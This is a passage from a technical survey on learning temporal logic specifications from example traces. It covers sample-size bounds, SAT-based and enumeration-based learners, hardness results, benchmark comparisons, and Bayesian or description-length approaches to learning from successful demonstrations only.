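In the goal-and-wet-floor example, ¬w U g wrongly accepts runs in which the robot reaches the goal dry and later walks onto wet floor. If one run in 500 does this, a tester needs about 1,500 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Errors this rare occurred when Roy and Huang tested 135 wrong formulas on random runs in simulated environments. Sixty runs exposed 3 of the formulas, and 300 runs exposed 21. They estimated that each undetected formula misclassified at most 0.2% of runs. Even at 0.2%, sixty runs have only an 11% chance of revealing the error. Whether such a formula is good enough depends on what happens in the runs it misclassifies.

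If someone can draw rejected traces at random from the failures alone, about 370 of them ensure, with 95% confidence, that every consistent formula among the 5.1 million accepts at most 5% of failures, however rare failures are in ordinary use. Another 370 accepted traces do the same for wrongly rejected successes. If failures make up 1% of ordinary runs, reaching the same standard by sampling those runs takes about 37,000 traces, nearly all of them successes. With a separate source of failures, the difficulty is getting representative failures rather than enough labels, because the guarantee covers only the kinds of failure that the source produces, in the proportions in which it produces them.

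### Tighter counts and VC dimension

The derivation adds up the risks that each bad formula fits all the labeled examples, as if these events never overlapped. According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, such a sum can be an extremely loose bound because different hypotheses often make the same mistakes.

Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) measured some of this overlap in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*. They enumerated formulas up to size 8, where full enumeration starts to become impractical, and kept one formula for each pattern of truth values over all the steps of the sample. They then counted the distinct labellings these formulas gave to whole traces. Over 780 learning tasks, there were on average 3.54 times as many formulas as labellings, with a range from 1.09 to 48.22.

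Removing duplicate formulas helps the search more than it helps the bound. Even if every hundred formulas in the class shared one meaning, counting meanings instead of formulas would save only ln(100)/0.05 ≈ 92 traces. Restricting the class so that it grows more slowly with formula size lowers the bound more. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, study formulas with a fixed number of binary operators such as ∧ and U. Long runs of unary operators mostly collapse (FF p means F p, and F X p means X F p), so the number of inequivalent formulas grows only polynomially with size, and the number of labels that suffice grows only logarithmically.

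The standard replacement for |H| is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of traces that the formulas in a class can label in every possible way. Labelling h traces in all 2^h ways takes at least 2^h formulas, so for 5.1 million formulas the dimension is at most 22. Without a size limit, LTLf can fit any labelling, so its VC dimension is infinite and no sample size works for every distribution.

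For a finite class of this size, a bound based on VC dimension requires more traces than one based on counting the formulas. *Learning Complexity Dimensions for a Continuous-Time Control System* uses an explicit bound for learners that fit the whole sample, with a leading term of (8 · VC/ε) · log₂(8e/ε). At ε = 0.05, this term is about 1,400 traces even for a VC dimension of 1, nearly four times the number from counting formulas.

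VC dimension is more useful where a size limit leaves infinitely many formulas. This happens in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for real-valued signals, because its formulas contain numerical thresholds and time limits. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) proves a sample bound for STL using a different measure of complexity, and reports that the bound far exceeds the few hundred examples that worked in practice. But each example there is a formula, and the task is to predict how well a random process will satisfy it, so the result doesn't establish how many labelled traces are needed to identify an STL rule.

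Ronca and colleagues cite a 1997 theorem by Ishigami and Tani that learning an automaton with n states over k input letters takes a number of samples proportional to k · n · log n. The smallest automaton for an LTLf formula can be far larger than the formula, so this bound can be much worse than one based on formula size.

Ronca and colleagues bound the number of samples without counting states by building automata as cascades, in which each component reads the input and the outputs of the components before it. Cascades of flip-flops, which store one bit each, can express exactly what LTLf can. In their example, an agent must either collect wood, iron and fire in any order or collect steel, and then use a factory. For tasks of this kind with d subtasks, the sample bound grows as d², while the smallest automaton has at least on the order of 2^d states.

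LTLf can also state this task briefly by joining conditions such as F(wood ∧ F factory), and counting formulas then gives a bound that grows as d log d. The cascade result would matter more for a rule with a short cascade but a long formula. It covers only how much data is enough, and Ronca and colleagues leave the learning algorithm to future work.

### When the learner chooses the traces

A learner that can choose traces can query a rare failure such as {g}{w} directly, without waiting for the robot to produce it.

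Suppose the class contains the target and the learner can find a distinguishing trace for every inequivalent pair of formulas. While two inequivalent candidates remain, the learner can ask for the label of a trace that distinguishes them, which eliminates at least one. Roy and Huang use this argument to prove that N − 1 queries are always enough, where N is the number of inequivalent formulas in the class.

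The lower bound comes from counting sequences of answers. k yes-or-no answers can form at most 2^k different sequences. Each target must produce a different sequence for the learner to tell them apart, so some target requires at least log₂ N queries. If all 5.1 million formulas were inequivalent, the lower bound would be 23 queries and the upper bound 5,099,999.

Two small classes, each with 1,024 formulas, show why the number of labels needed can differ. In the first, a floor has ten zones, and each formula forbids the robot from entering any zone in a particular subset. The learner asks about ten runs, each entering only one zone, with a different zone for each run. Each answer settles whether that zone is forbidden and halves the version space, so ten queries (log₂ 1,024) are enough.

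In the second class, each formula fixes the truth value of a proposition p at each of the first ten steps and ignores the rest of the trace. A trace can match only one of the 1,024 patterns, so a rejection eliminates only one formula. In the worst case the learner needs 1,023 queries, which equals the upper bound.

A learner gets close to the lower bound when it can keep finding traces that about half of the remaining formulas accept. Even if some labels eliminate as little as a quarter of the remaining formulas, 54 queries are enough to narrow 5.1 million candidates to one.

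Rules of certain forms can also be learned efficiently from queries. Fortin and colleagues prove that a learner can identify a single chain of X and F in polynomial time using membership queries if it knows the target's size in advance. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Queries Mediated by an Ontology* proves a related result for a richer language, where the learner must know the nesting depth. If the language uses the strict version of F instead, a polynomial number of queries is enough even when the learner doesn't know the depth.

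The lower bound does not apply to equivalence queries, because a counterexample carries more information than a yes-or-no answer. In the combination lock example, the learner can propose "false", which rejects every trace. Any counterexample is then a trace that matches the right pattern, so it reveals that pattern immediately. More generally, the learner can propose the majority vote of all remaining formulas. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of them, so 5.1 million formulas allow at most 22 counterexamples.

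*Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) uses a finer measure, the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best possible learner may have to make. For automata with n states that read binary strings, it is at most of order n log n. Predicting by majority vote over millions of formulas has a drawback, since the vote is usually not a short formula itself and a person could hardly judge whether it is right.

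### Why there is no standard number or ratio

The same two classes show why no fixed ratio of rejected to accepted traces, such as one to one, can work in general. In the zone example, a rule that forbids k zones needs exactly k rejected traces. For each forbidden zone, a looser rule permits that zone but still forbids the others, and only a run that enters that zone and no other forbidden one can eliminate the looser rule. A single accepted run through all the permitted zones eliminates every stricter rule. The best ratio is therefore 3 to 1 for a rule with three forbidden zones and 9 to 1 for a rule with nine. A rule with no forbidden zones needs no rejected traces.

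For the combination lock, the rule can be identified from one accepted trace or from 1,023 rejected ones. If every formula in that class is negated, it can be identified from one rejected trace or from 1,023 accepted ones.

Enlarging the class of formulas can change how many labels suffice for the same target. Ten Cate and colleagues showed that p ∧ X p loses its teaching set once the language includes ∨. The number also depends on how the traces are chosen. Someone who picks them by hand can cover a forbidden zone with one rejected run. If the robot enters that zone and no other forbidden one in 1 of every 1,000 random runs, it takes about 3,000 random runs to be 95% sure of including such a run, and nearly all the others may be successes.

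## Tests on fixed sets of accepted and rejected traces

In most experiments, the learner receives a set of accepted and rejected traces fixed in advance, rather than traces picked one at a time, and the experimenters examine the formula it returns. Neider and Gavran set the pattern for these tests in 2018 with an algorithm that turns the search for a formula into a problem in Boolean logic.

### Learning as a satisfiability problem

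A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a Boolean formula and looks for values of its variables that make it true. Neider and Gavran fix a size n and write a Boolean formula that has a solution exactly when some LTL formula of size n is consistent with the sample. They define size as the number of distinct subformulas, so ¬ counts as a symbol and a repeated subformula counts once.

The first group of variables describes the unknown LTL formula as a graph with n numbered nodes, one for each subformula. Node n is the whole formula, node 1 is a proposition, and every node has a higher number than its children.

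- x(i,λ) is true if node i carries the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
- l(i,j) is true if node j is the left child of node i, and r(i,j) is true if node j is the right child.

Constraints on these variables give each node exactly one label, and give each node after the first exactly one left child and one right child. If an operator takes only one child, the encoding ignores the other.

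The second group covers the traces. For each trace τ, the variable y(i,t,τ) is true if the subformula at node i is true at step t. The constraints on these variables copy the meaning of each operator:

- If node i is the proposition g, y(i,t,τ) is true exactly when g holds at step t of τ.
- If node i is ¬ with child j, y(i,t,τ) is the opposite of y(j,t,τ).
- If node i is X with child j, y(i,t,τ) equals y(j,t+1,τ). At the end of an infinite trace's stored loop, the next step is the start of the loop. On a finite trace, X is false at the last step.
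- If node i is U, the constraint applies the definition of until in the same way, using the values of both children from step t on.

The last constraints encode the labels. For each accepted trace τ, they require y(n,1,τ), which means that the whole formula is true at the first step, and for each rejected trace τ they require ¬y(n,1,τ).

The learner tries n = 1, then n = 2, and so on until the solver finds a solution. It then builds the formula from the values of the x, l and r variables. The search must end, because the long disjunction from the first section fits any sample in which no trace is both accepted and rejected. The first formula found is a smallest one that fits the sample. The number of variables grows in proportion to n² + n·L, where L is the total length of the traces.

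Later solver-based tools kept much of this encoding. Neider and Roy describe one version that works out the possible graph shapes in advance so that several searches can run in parallel, and another that makes some labels optional to allow for mistakes.

### What one more rejected trace changes

Suppose the accepted traces are {}{g} and {g} and the rejected trace is {}{}, where g again means that the robot has reached its goal and w that it is on wet floor. With n = 1, the only candidates are g and w, and both are false at the first step of the accepted trace {}{g}. With n = 2, the solver finds F g, the only two-node formula that fits. It is true at the first step of both accepted traces and false at the first step of {}{}.

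Adding {w}{g} as a second rejected trace rules out F g, which accepts it, so there is no longer a solution with n = 2. A consistent formula must contain both g and w. With n = 3, that leaves one node for an operator, and no single operator applied to g and w fits all four labels. With n = 4, the solver returns ¬w U g or the equivalent formula (w → g) U g.

Adding a third rejected trace, {g}{w}, rules out every formula with four or fewer nodes. The five-node formula ¬w U G g, the overly restrictive alternative from the first section, still fits all five labels. The target, F g ∧ G ¬w, has six nodes, so the learner can't return it while any five-node formula fits. Ruling out ¬w U G g requires an accepted trace that violates it, such as {g}{}.

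Adding an accepted or rejected trace to a sample cannot shorten the smallest formula that fits it, because every formula that fits the larger sample also fits the smaller one. A sample with no examples of some kind of failure therefore tends to produce a formula that is too short and omits the condition that rules out that failure.

Neider and Gavran tested the algorithm on 192 samples. They took nine rule patterns that are common in practice, such as G ¬p, and sorted random traces by whether they satisfied the rule. Each sample included an extra proposition, as noise, that did not appear in the rule. The samples contained between 50 and 5,000 traces, and the learner often timed out on those with more than 2,000.

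### Decision trees

To handle larger samples, Neider and Gavran's second algorithm runs the SAT-based learner on small subsets of the traces. It repeats this until, for every accepted trace and every rejected trace, at least one learned formula accepts the first and rejects the second. A standard decision-tree learner then uses these formulas as yes-or-no checks. Each path to an "accept" leaf is a conjunction of checks or their negations, and the tree is the disjunction of these paths.

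The result is still consistent with the whole sample, because the checks separate every pair and the learner does not prune the tree. However, the method no longer guarantees a smallest formula. On the 192 samples, the formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those from the first algorithm. About 70% were the same size, and a few were four times as large. With subsets of three traces per label, the method never timed out.

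The results for different subset sizes suggest how many traces the learner needs. The trees contained 3.05 checks on average with three traces per label, 1.47 with six, and 1.2 with ten. At an average of 1.2, at least four in five trees had only one check. In those trees, a single formula learned from ten accepted and ten rejected traces classified the entire sample. Neider and Gavran noticed that one of the learned formulas was often the rule that had generated the sample. However, they increased the number of accepted and rejected traces together, so we can't tell from these averages how much the extra rejected traces contributed.

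Neider and Gavran also tried the SAT-based learner on the leader election protocol of Apache Zookeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems. Under one schedule of messages, the nodes commit to different leaders. They generated 20 event orderings from this schedule and 20 from a schedule in which the nodes agree. They used the inconsistent runs as the accepted traces because they wanted a description of the inconsistency. The learner returned ¬recv(2,1) U comm(1), which means that node 1 commits to a leader before it receives a message from node 2. That is the actual difference between the two schedules. But all forty traces come from these two schedules, so the formula may miss other ways the nodes could end up disagreeing.

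### Why the smallest formula is hard to find

Mascle and colleagues studied all 32 sets of operators drawn from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, using finite traces in which exactly one letter holds at each step. If a set avoids the hard combinations named earlier (X with ∧ or ∨, F with ∧, and G with ∨), an algorithm can find a smallest consistent formula in polynomial time for a fixed alphabet. F with ∨ and G with ∧ are among these easy cases. For the other sets, the problem remains NP-complete even with only two or three letters.

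The easy languages are too weak for many tasks. Even "visit the office and later the container" needs both F and ∧. An approximate answer can sometimes be computed efficiently, though. For formulas built from X and ∧, Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that returns a formula at most three times the smallest size.

If the alphabet can grow with the problem, learning formulas built from F and ∨ is also NP-complete, and the proof needs only one rejected trace. Each accepted trace contains some of the letters a₁ to aₘ and b everywhere else, and the rejected trace contains only b. The formula F(a₂ ∨ a₅) fits if every accepted trace contains a₂ or a₅. Finding a shortest formula therefore means finding the smallest set of letters aᵢ that includes at least one from every accepted trace. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

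Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, extend the result to full LTL over infinite traces, including until. They show how to turn a Boolean satisfiability problem into a learning problem. One of their examples is

x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃).

The learning problem has one proposition for each variable and another for its negation. Each clause becomes an accepted trace in which the propositions for that clause hold at every step. Each variable also gets an accepted trace, in which both of its propositions hold at every step. The only rejected trace is one in which no proposition ever holds.

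With three variables, the size limit is five, enough for a disjunction of three propositions such as x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃. A disjunction that picks one proposition per variable represents an assignment of true or false to the variables. It accepts every clause's trace exactly when that assignment satisfies every clause. Most of the proof shows that if any formula within the size limit, temporal or not, fits, then one of these disjunctions fits too.

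A sample with very few rejected traces can still be hard to learn from. In both proofs, the single rejected trace rules out formulas that accept every trace, and the accepted traces make the problem hard.

### Later tools and their tests

Because of this hardness, many later tools search a narrower language or no longer guarantee a smallest formula. Scarlet, by Raha and colleagues, does both. Bolt, by Bathie and colleagues, handles all of LTLf but may return a formula larger than necessary. ATLAS, by Zhang and colleagues, still looks for a smallest formula but lets the user restrict its form. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1Mine, which learns formulas of one fixed form suited to constructing controllers automatically.

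| Tests | Source of the rejected traces | Traces per task | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neider and Gavran | Random traces that violate a known rule | 50 to 5,000 in total | A consistent formula |
| Scarlet | Random traces from an automaton for the negated rule | 50 to 2,000 in total | A consistent formula |
| Bolt | Mostly random rejecting runs of the rule's automaton | 5, 20 or 100 of each label | A consistent formula |
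| ATLAS, with constraints | System models, or negating one part of the rule | 4 to 200 in total | A formula from a list of expected answers |
| GR1Mine | Half from a solver, half from random sampling | 20 of each label | A consistent formula |

Scarlet first builds formulas that put events in a fixed order, such as F(p ∧ F X q), and then joins them with ∧ and ∨. It does not use the until operator.

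Raha and colleagues also changed the method for generating samples. They point out that when random traces are sorted by a rule, a formula much smaller than the rule can often separate the two groups. Sorting is also slow for a rule such as G p, because nearly all random traces receive the same label. They instead translate the rule into an automaton and draw accepted traces from it, then draw rejected traces from the automaton for the rule's negation.

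On 256 samples made this way, with a limit of 900 seconds, Scarlet timed out on 13, and Neider and Gavran's SAT-based tool timed out on 85. Raha and colleagues mainly compared running times and formula sizes, but they report one case of recovering the original rule, which was to visit five regions in any order. Each sample had 200 traces. Scarlet found the exact formula in 0.7 seconds on average, then kept looking for a smaller one until it timed out.

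Those speeds have since been surpassed. Bolt enumerates formulas up to size 8 and, if none of them fits, records which traces each one accepts. It then looks for a combination of these formulas, using ∧ and ∨, that accepts all the accepted traces and none of the rejected ones. Such a combination exists exactly when, for every pair of an accepted and a rejected trace, some enumerated formula accepts the first and rejects the second. Neider and Gavran's decision trees rely on the same condition.

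Bathie and colleagues assembled 15,595 tasks from ten families. With a limit of 60 seconds, Bolt solved 14,374 of them and Scarlet 11,468, and Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks. One family of 81 tasks is based on the rule patterns that Neider and Gavran used, and Bolt solved all of these in less than a hundredth of a second on average. A 2024 program by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger runs on graphics processors and can only handle traces shorter than 64 steps. Of the 11,038 tasks within that limit, it solved 10,948 and Bolt solved 10,259.

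In one family, each task has a single accepted trace and many near misses, which are rejected traces that differ from it in only a few places. Bolt solved 304 of these 500 tasks and Scarlet only 3. The other families have more than one accepted trace per task, so the results do not isolate the effect of near misses.

A task in this collection counts as solved when the tool finds a consistent formula. For the smallest tasks, with five traces of each label, this is weak evidence that the tool has found the original rule. Ten traces can be labelled in only 1,024 ways. If the 5.1 million formulas that Roy and Huang generated at a size limit of 8 were spread evenly over these labellings, about 5,000 would fit each one. Many of those would be equivalent, but a wrong formula could still easily fit.

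### Fitting the sample and recovering the rule

A formula fits the sample if it is consistent with every label. It recovers the rule if it is also equivalent to the rule on all other traces. Zhang and colleagues' tests with constraints come closest to measuring recovery. The researchers listed the acceptable formulas for 138 problems in advance and counted a problem as solved only if the tool produced one of those formulas within 180 seconds.

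| Problems | Number | ATLAS | SAT-based tool of Neider and Gavran | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for two processes that share a resource | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety of a voting machine | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Repairing a robot arm's rule | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weakening a rule that is too strict | 78 | 53 | 30 | 11 |

All three tools received the same traces, but ATLAS also received constraints on the formula, and LTLSketcher received the closest template it could express. The SAT-based tool received neither, so Zhang and colleagues let it list consistent formulas one after another until an expected one appeared. It reached one in 35 of the 138 problems. The count is low partly because many other formulas fit the traces and partly because the tool is slow, but the results do not show how much each contributed.

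In the robot-arm problems, the existing rule is to reach a green region and avoid a red one, and the designer now also wants the arm to visit a blue region. Zhang and colleagues made the rejected traces by negating part of the intended rule. For example, a run that reaches green and avoids red but never visits blue rules out any formula that omits the new condition. ATLAS solved all 20 problems when set to keep as much of the old rule as possible. The SAT-based tool, given the same traces but no old rule, solved one.

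Better traces are sometimes hard to get, as a case with the two processes shows. In the rejected trace, both processes wait for each other forever. The analyst wants a rule of the form G(φ → F ψ) that excludes this. LTLSketcher may return "a process that waits eventually returns to its first instruction", while the analyst would prefer "a process that waits eventually uses the resource". Both formulas reject the deadlocked trace. To rule out the first formula, the analyst would need a rejected trace in which a process stops waiting and starts over without using the resource. This program cannot produce such a trace, so somebody would have to write it by hand.

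GR1Mine learns GR(1) formulas, which state that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system meets certain guarantees. Each assumption or guarantee is a condition that must hold at the first step, at every step, or infinitely often. If the environment breaks an assumption, the whole formula is true whatever the system does. A rejected trace must therefore meet every assumption and break at least one guarantee. A solver generated half of the rejected traces, and these were constructed to meet this requirement.

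Within three minutes, GR1Mine found a consistent formula for all 60 tasks based on GR(1) specifications and for 38 of 60 tasks based on other specifications. Each of the 98 formulas is realizable, meaning that some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. This makes them usable, but Kouteili and colleagues do not evaluate whether they are equivalent to the original specifications.

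For comparison, Kouteili and colleagues ran ATLAS on the same 120 tasks without constraints. It found consistent formulas for 51 of them. Twelve of these formulas are unrealizable, and Kouteili and colleagues describe the rest as trivial, such as F x or short disjunctions. For the specification of a buffer that serves many senders, ATLAS returned a formula that requires only that sender 16 eventually make a request. This formula separates all 20 accepted traces from all 20 rejected ones, but it is far too permissive as a specification because it accepts every run in which sender 16 makes a request, however badly the buffer behaves.

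If sender 16's requests had nothing to do with the labels, this formula would have at most a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance, or about one in a trillion, of classifying all 40 traces correctly. Something in the specification or in the way the experimenters generated the traces almost certainly linked the requests to the labels. A learner cannot tell whether such a link is part of the rule or an accident of how the traces were generated.

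### Rejected traces that are too easy

The goal-and-wet-floor rule, F g ∧ G ¬w, shows how random rejected traces can hide half of a task. Suppose each trace has ten steps, and each step is {}, {g} or {w}. Of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible traces, the rule accepts the 1,023 that contain g and never w, and rejects the other 58,026.

Every rejected trace contains w except the run of ten empty steps, in which the robot stays dry but never arrives. A random sample of 100 different rejected traces has about a 1 in 580 chance of including that run. Without it, G ¬w fits every label and has half as many nodes as the target, so a learner that looks for the smallest formula will not return the full rule.

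Testing the formula on new random traces would not reveal the problem, because G ¬w misclassifies only one trace in 59,049. Sampling accepted and rejected traces separately, as Raha and colleagues do, ensures that the sample has enough accepted traces, which make up less than 2% of all traces here. But it does not help find the missing failure if every rejected trace of a given length is equally likely. Negating one part of the rule at a time produces that failure, because only the empty run satisfies G ¬w but not F g.

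None of the papers on these tools reports an experiment that tests directly how much this matters by keeping the target and the accepted traces fixed, changing only the number or kind of rejected traces, and counting the failures that the learned formula still accepts. Raha and colleagues increased the number of traces from 200 to 100,000 but measured only running time. Bathie and colleagues used 5, 20 or 100 traces of each label but report results by family, not by number of traces. Kouteili and colleagues tried trace lengths from 4 to 8 in preliminary runs and found that longer traces did not capture more complex parts of the specifications.

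Raha and colleagues report results for samples they drew from automata and for an older set of 98 samples made by sorting random traces. The smallest consistent formulas had an average size of 3.84 on the older set and 3.07 on the new samples. If random sorting made samples too easy, the formulas should have been smaller on the older set. However, these averages cover only the samples that every tool finished, and the two sets may contain different mixes of rules, so the comparison does not show which way of making rejected traces brings a learner closer to the intended rule.

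## Preferring short or specific formulas in place of rejected traces

When no rejected traces are available, the learner needs another way to choose among the formulas that fit. It can prefer shorter formulas or formulas that accept fewer traces. The word "size" is used for both length and the number of traces accepted, which is confusing because the two preferences conflict when the learner has only accepted traces.

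### Why each preference fails alone

A length penalty favours formulas with fewer symbols, so without rejected traces it leads straight to "true", however many successes the learner sees.

A specificity preference favours formulas that accept fewer traces. Take the accepted traces {}{g} and {g} from the goal-and-wet-floor example, with a dry goal. The formula

(g ∧ ¬X true) ∨ (¬g ∧ ¬w ∧ X(g ∧ ¬X true))

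accepts these two traces and no others, so no consistent formula is more specific. But it is only a list of the examples, and each new accepted trace would just make the list longer.

A learner can avoid both extremes by choosing the most specific formula within a length limit, or by combining length and specificity in one score. Gold's theorem means neither approach can work for every LTLf formula, but either might work for the formulas people want.

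### The most specific formula within a size limit

Roy and colleagues allow at most n distinct subformulas. They look for a formula within this limit that fits all the accepted traces and is as specific as possible, meaning that no other such formula accepts a strictly smaller set of traces. Several formulas can qualify. With n = 2, both F g and ¬w fit the two traces above, and neither is more specific than the other, since only F g accepts {w}{g} and only ¬w accepts {}{}.

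The choice of n largely determines how general the learned formula is. The target F g ∧ G ¬w has six distinct subformulas, so a limit below six excludes it. With these two traces, a limit of six or more doesn't produce the target either, because the overly restrictive ¬w U G g has only five subformulas, fits both traces and accepts strictly fewer traces than the target. It remains a candidate until the user adds an accepted trace such as {g}{}. A learner that prefers specific formulas therefore depends on varied accepted traces, much as a learner that penalizes length depends on rejected ones.

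Although nobody supplies rejected traces here, the search generates its own. One of the two LTLf algorithms by Roy and colleagues keeps a current formula φ and asks a solver for another fitting formula φ′. What happens next depends on how the two compare:

- If φ′ is equivalent to φ, the algorithm discards φ′.
- If φ′ is strictly more specific, it replaces φ. The algorithm also adds a trace that φ accepts and φ′ rejects to its negative examples, so φ cannot come back.
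- If φ′ accepts some trace that φ rejects, the algorithm adds that trace to the negative examples, which eliminates φ′.

Nobody has judged these negative examples, so they are not rejected traces in the usual sense, and some may be acceptable. For example, when the search moves from F g to the more specific F G g ("the robot ends at the goal"), it may add {g}{} as a negative example, even though the intended task allows that run.

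The other algorithm encodes part of the comparison in the solver's constraints. To guarantee a most specific formula, it would have to consider traces of up to 2^(2^(n+1)) steps, which is 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps for n = 10. In their experiments, Roy and colleagues limited traces to 8 steps and gave up the guarantee.

They tested both algorithms on twelve rules built from common patterns, with 10,000 accepted traces of ten steps for each rule and a size limit of 10. The algorithm with the 8-step cutoff was faster, and in five of the twelve cases it found a formula at least as specific as the original rule, meaning one that excludes everything the rule excludes. The other algorithm did so in three. Even with 10,000 accepted traces per rule, the faster algorithm failed to find such a formula in seven cases.

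The set-up may partly explain this. Two of the twelve rules have more than ten distinct subformulas, so the learner could not have returned them as written, and each run had a time limit of 1,000 seconds. Even the five better cases don't show that the learner recovered the rule, because a formula that is more specific than the rule also rejects acceptable runs.

Roy and colleagues also used 10,000 traces from a simulated drone, which they sorted into three clusters. According to one learned formula, a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. According to another, the drone either always glides or never does. These descriptions of the flights are readable, but there was no known rule to check them against.

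### Trading length against specificity

The minimum description length principle replaces the fixed limit with a trade-off. Imagine having to write down the data in two parts, beginning with a formula and then identifying the traces among all those that the formula accepts. If the formula accepts M traces of the relevant length, identifying one of them takes log₂ M bits. For m accepted traces, the best formula is the one that minimises

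(bits to write the formula) + m · log₂ M.

A longer formula takes extra bits to encode, but only once. If it is also more specific, it reduces the bits needed to encode every trace, so with enough traces the total saving exceeds the extra bits for the formula.

The second term expresses the size principle in different units. If a demonstrator picks at random from the M traces that a formula accepts, each trace has probability 1/M. A formula that accepts half as many traces therefore makes each observed trace twice as probable.

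The number of successes needed to replace a rejected trace depends on how many traces the missing condition excludes. Of the 59,049 ten-step traces in the earlier example, G ¬w accepts 1,024 and the target F g ∧ G ¬w accepts 1,023. Each accepted trace multiplies the odds of the target over "true" by about 58, so a handful of successes is enough to reject "true". The same trace multiplies the odds of the target over G ¬w by only 1,024/1,023. If the prior penalises each subformula by one bit, the target starts three bits behind G ¬w and needs about 2,130 successes to catch up. A single rejected trace, the run of ten empty steps, would rule out G ¬w.

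Göbl's bachelor's thesis, *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples* (2023), applies description length to LTL. The thesis, from Bernd Finkbeiner's research group at Saarland University, compares several scores that each combine a formula's length with a measure of how much the formula accepts.

One measure is the share of all infinite traces that satisfy the formula, taken in the limit. It cannot distinguish G F a, which requires a to keep recurring, from "true", because almost every random infinite trace satisfies G F a. A similar problem arises under one reading that Göbl uses for finite traces, where a trace is acceptable if some continuation would satisfy the formula. Every finite trace then satisfies F a, since a could still happen later.

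These scores also depart from the principle by counting specificity only once, however many traces there are. In one of the thesis's tests, the target is G(a → (b ∨ c)) and the traces have ten steps. "True" scores 30 bits, all for specificity. The target scores 28.07 bits for specificity and 2.58 for length, or 30.66 in total after rounding, so "true" ranks first. If the score counted specificity once per trace, the target would rank first with two or more traces (for two, 58.7 bits against 60). Göbl instead gets the target to first place in this test by rescaling the length term.

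For each rule, Göbl generated 5,000 random formulas, kept those (and those of their subformulas) that fit the accepted traces, and ranked them. The best score for infinite traces gave these results, where success means that the target or an equivalent formula was among the top five:

| Rules | 50 traces | 100 traces | 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rules from an earlier study | 6 | 7 | 10 |
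| Nine of the patterns that Roy and colleagues used | 6 | not given | 8 |

Göbl concludes that this approach needs far less data than the 10,000 traces per rule that Roy and colleagues used. The comparison is not quite fair, because Roy and colleagues may have needed fewer traces than they supplied. Ranking the right formula in the top five is also easier than returning it, especially when the alternatives are a few thousand random formulas rather than all formulas up to some size.

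### Counting conditions instead of traces

In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, avoided counting traces altogether by counting the conditions in a formula. Every candidate is a conjunction of three kinds of clause:

- G τ, a condition that must always hold, such as keeping away from a threat.
- π → F ω, a subtask that must be completed at some point if the circumstances π call for it.
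- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), an order in which one subtask must not be completed before another.

The user supplies the propositions and the roles each can play, so the learner only has to choose the clauses. In this class of formulas, a longer conjunction is generally more specific.

The prior includes each possible clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8, so it favors including clauses and does not penalize length. For the order of subtasks, Shah and colleagues tried three priors. Prior 1 puts all the subtasks in a single sequence. Prior 2 allows several sequences with no order between them. Prior 3 arranges the subtasks in trees, where each subtask must come before everything below it, and it tends to produce longer chains.

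To compute the likelihood, Shah and colleagues treat the 2^N true-or-false combinations of a formula's N clauses as equally likely. Only one combination makes every clause true, so the formula covers 1/2^N of the possibilities, and the size principle gives an accepted trace that satisfies it a weight of 2^N. If a trace satisfies both a five-clause formula and a two-clause formula, it favours the longer one by 2⁵ to 2², or 8 to 1. After ten such traces, the odds are about a billion to one. If a trace violates a formula, the formula gets a small weight ε, which the researchers chose so that one violation would cancel about four satisfying demonstrations.

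Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, extended the model to rejected traces. Of the 2^N combinations, 2^N − 1 make at least one clause false. A rejected trace that violates the formula therefore gets a weight of 2^N/(2^N − 1). For two formulas with N₁ and N₂ clauses that both reject the trace, the odds are

2^N₁ (2^N₂ − 1) / (2^N₂ (2^N₁ − 1)).

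With five clauses against two, this is (32 · 3)/(4 · 31), or about 0.77, so the rejected trace slightly favours the shorter formula. If each formula has at least one clause, a trace that both reject changes the odds by less than a factor of two. The effect is large only when one of the formulas accepts the trace, because that formula then gets the weight ε. In this model, accepted traces can build up strong support for a longer formula, while rejected traces mainly eliminate formulas that accept them.

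Shah and colleagues compared this with a likelihood that ignores complexity. It gives a trace the weight 1 − ε if the formula classifies it correctly and ε if not. When two formulas classify every trace correctly, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, however many traces there are.

The two likelihoods gave different results in the first synthetic scenario, where an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding five threats. With the complexity-based likelihood, the probability concentrated on fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated, and the learner came closer to the complete rule. With the other likelihood, the probability did not concentrate in this way. Formulas that were probable from the start and that no demonstration contradicted kept high probability, and these tended to be simple and uninformative.

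The choice of prior also mattered. In the same scenario, inference with prior 3 recovered more of the correct orderings from a few demonstrations, but it still did not recover the exact rule after 30, while inference with prior 2 did. In a second scenario, three of five places had a fixed order, and the true formula was among the top five under both priors after ten demonstrations. In a third scenario, which had five places and no required order, the true formula ranked first under both priors after ten demonstrations, though prior 3 led to more probability on formulas with unnecessary orderings.

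For comparison, Shah and colleagues ran TempLogIn, an earlier tool that needs both accepted and rejected traces. With three clauses, its formulas captured none of the three kinds of condition, and with five, it did not finish within 24 hours. These results reflect the tool's search method and language, so they are weak evidence about the value of rejected traces.

The researchers also recorded 71 demonstrations in which six people set a dinner table with up to eight pieces. The rule was to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, place every piece the meal called for, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With prior 2, the true formula was always among the top five.

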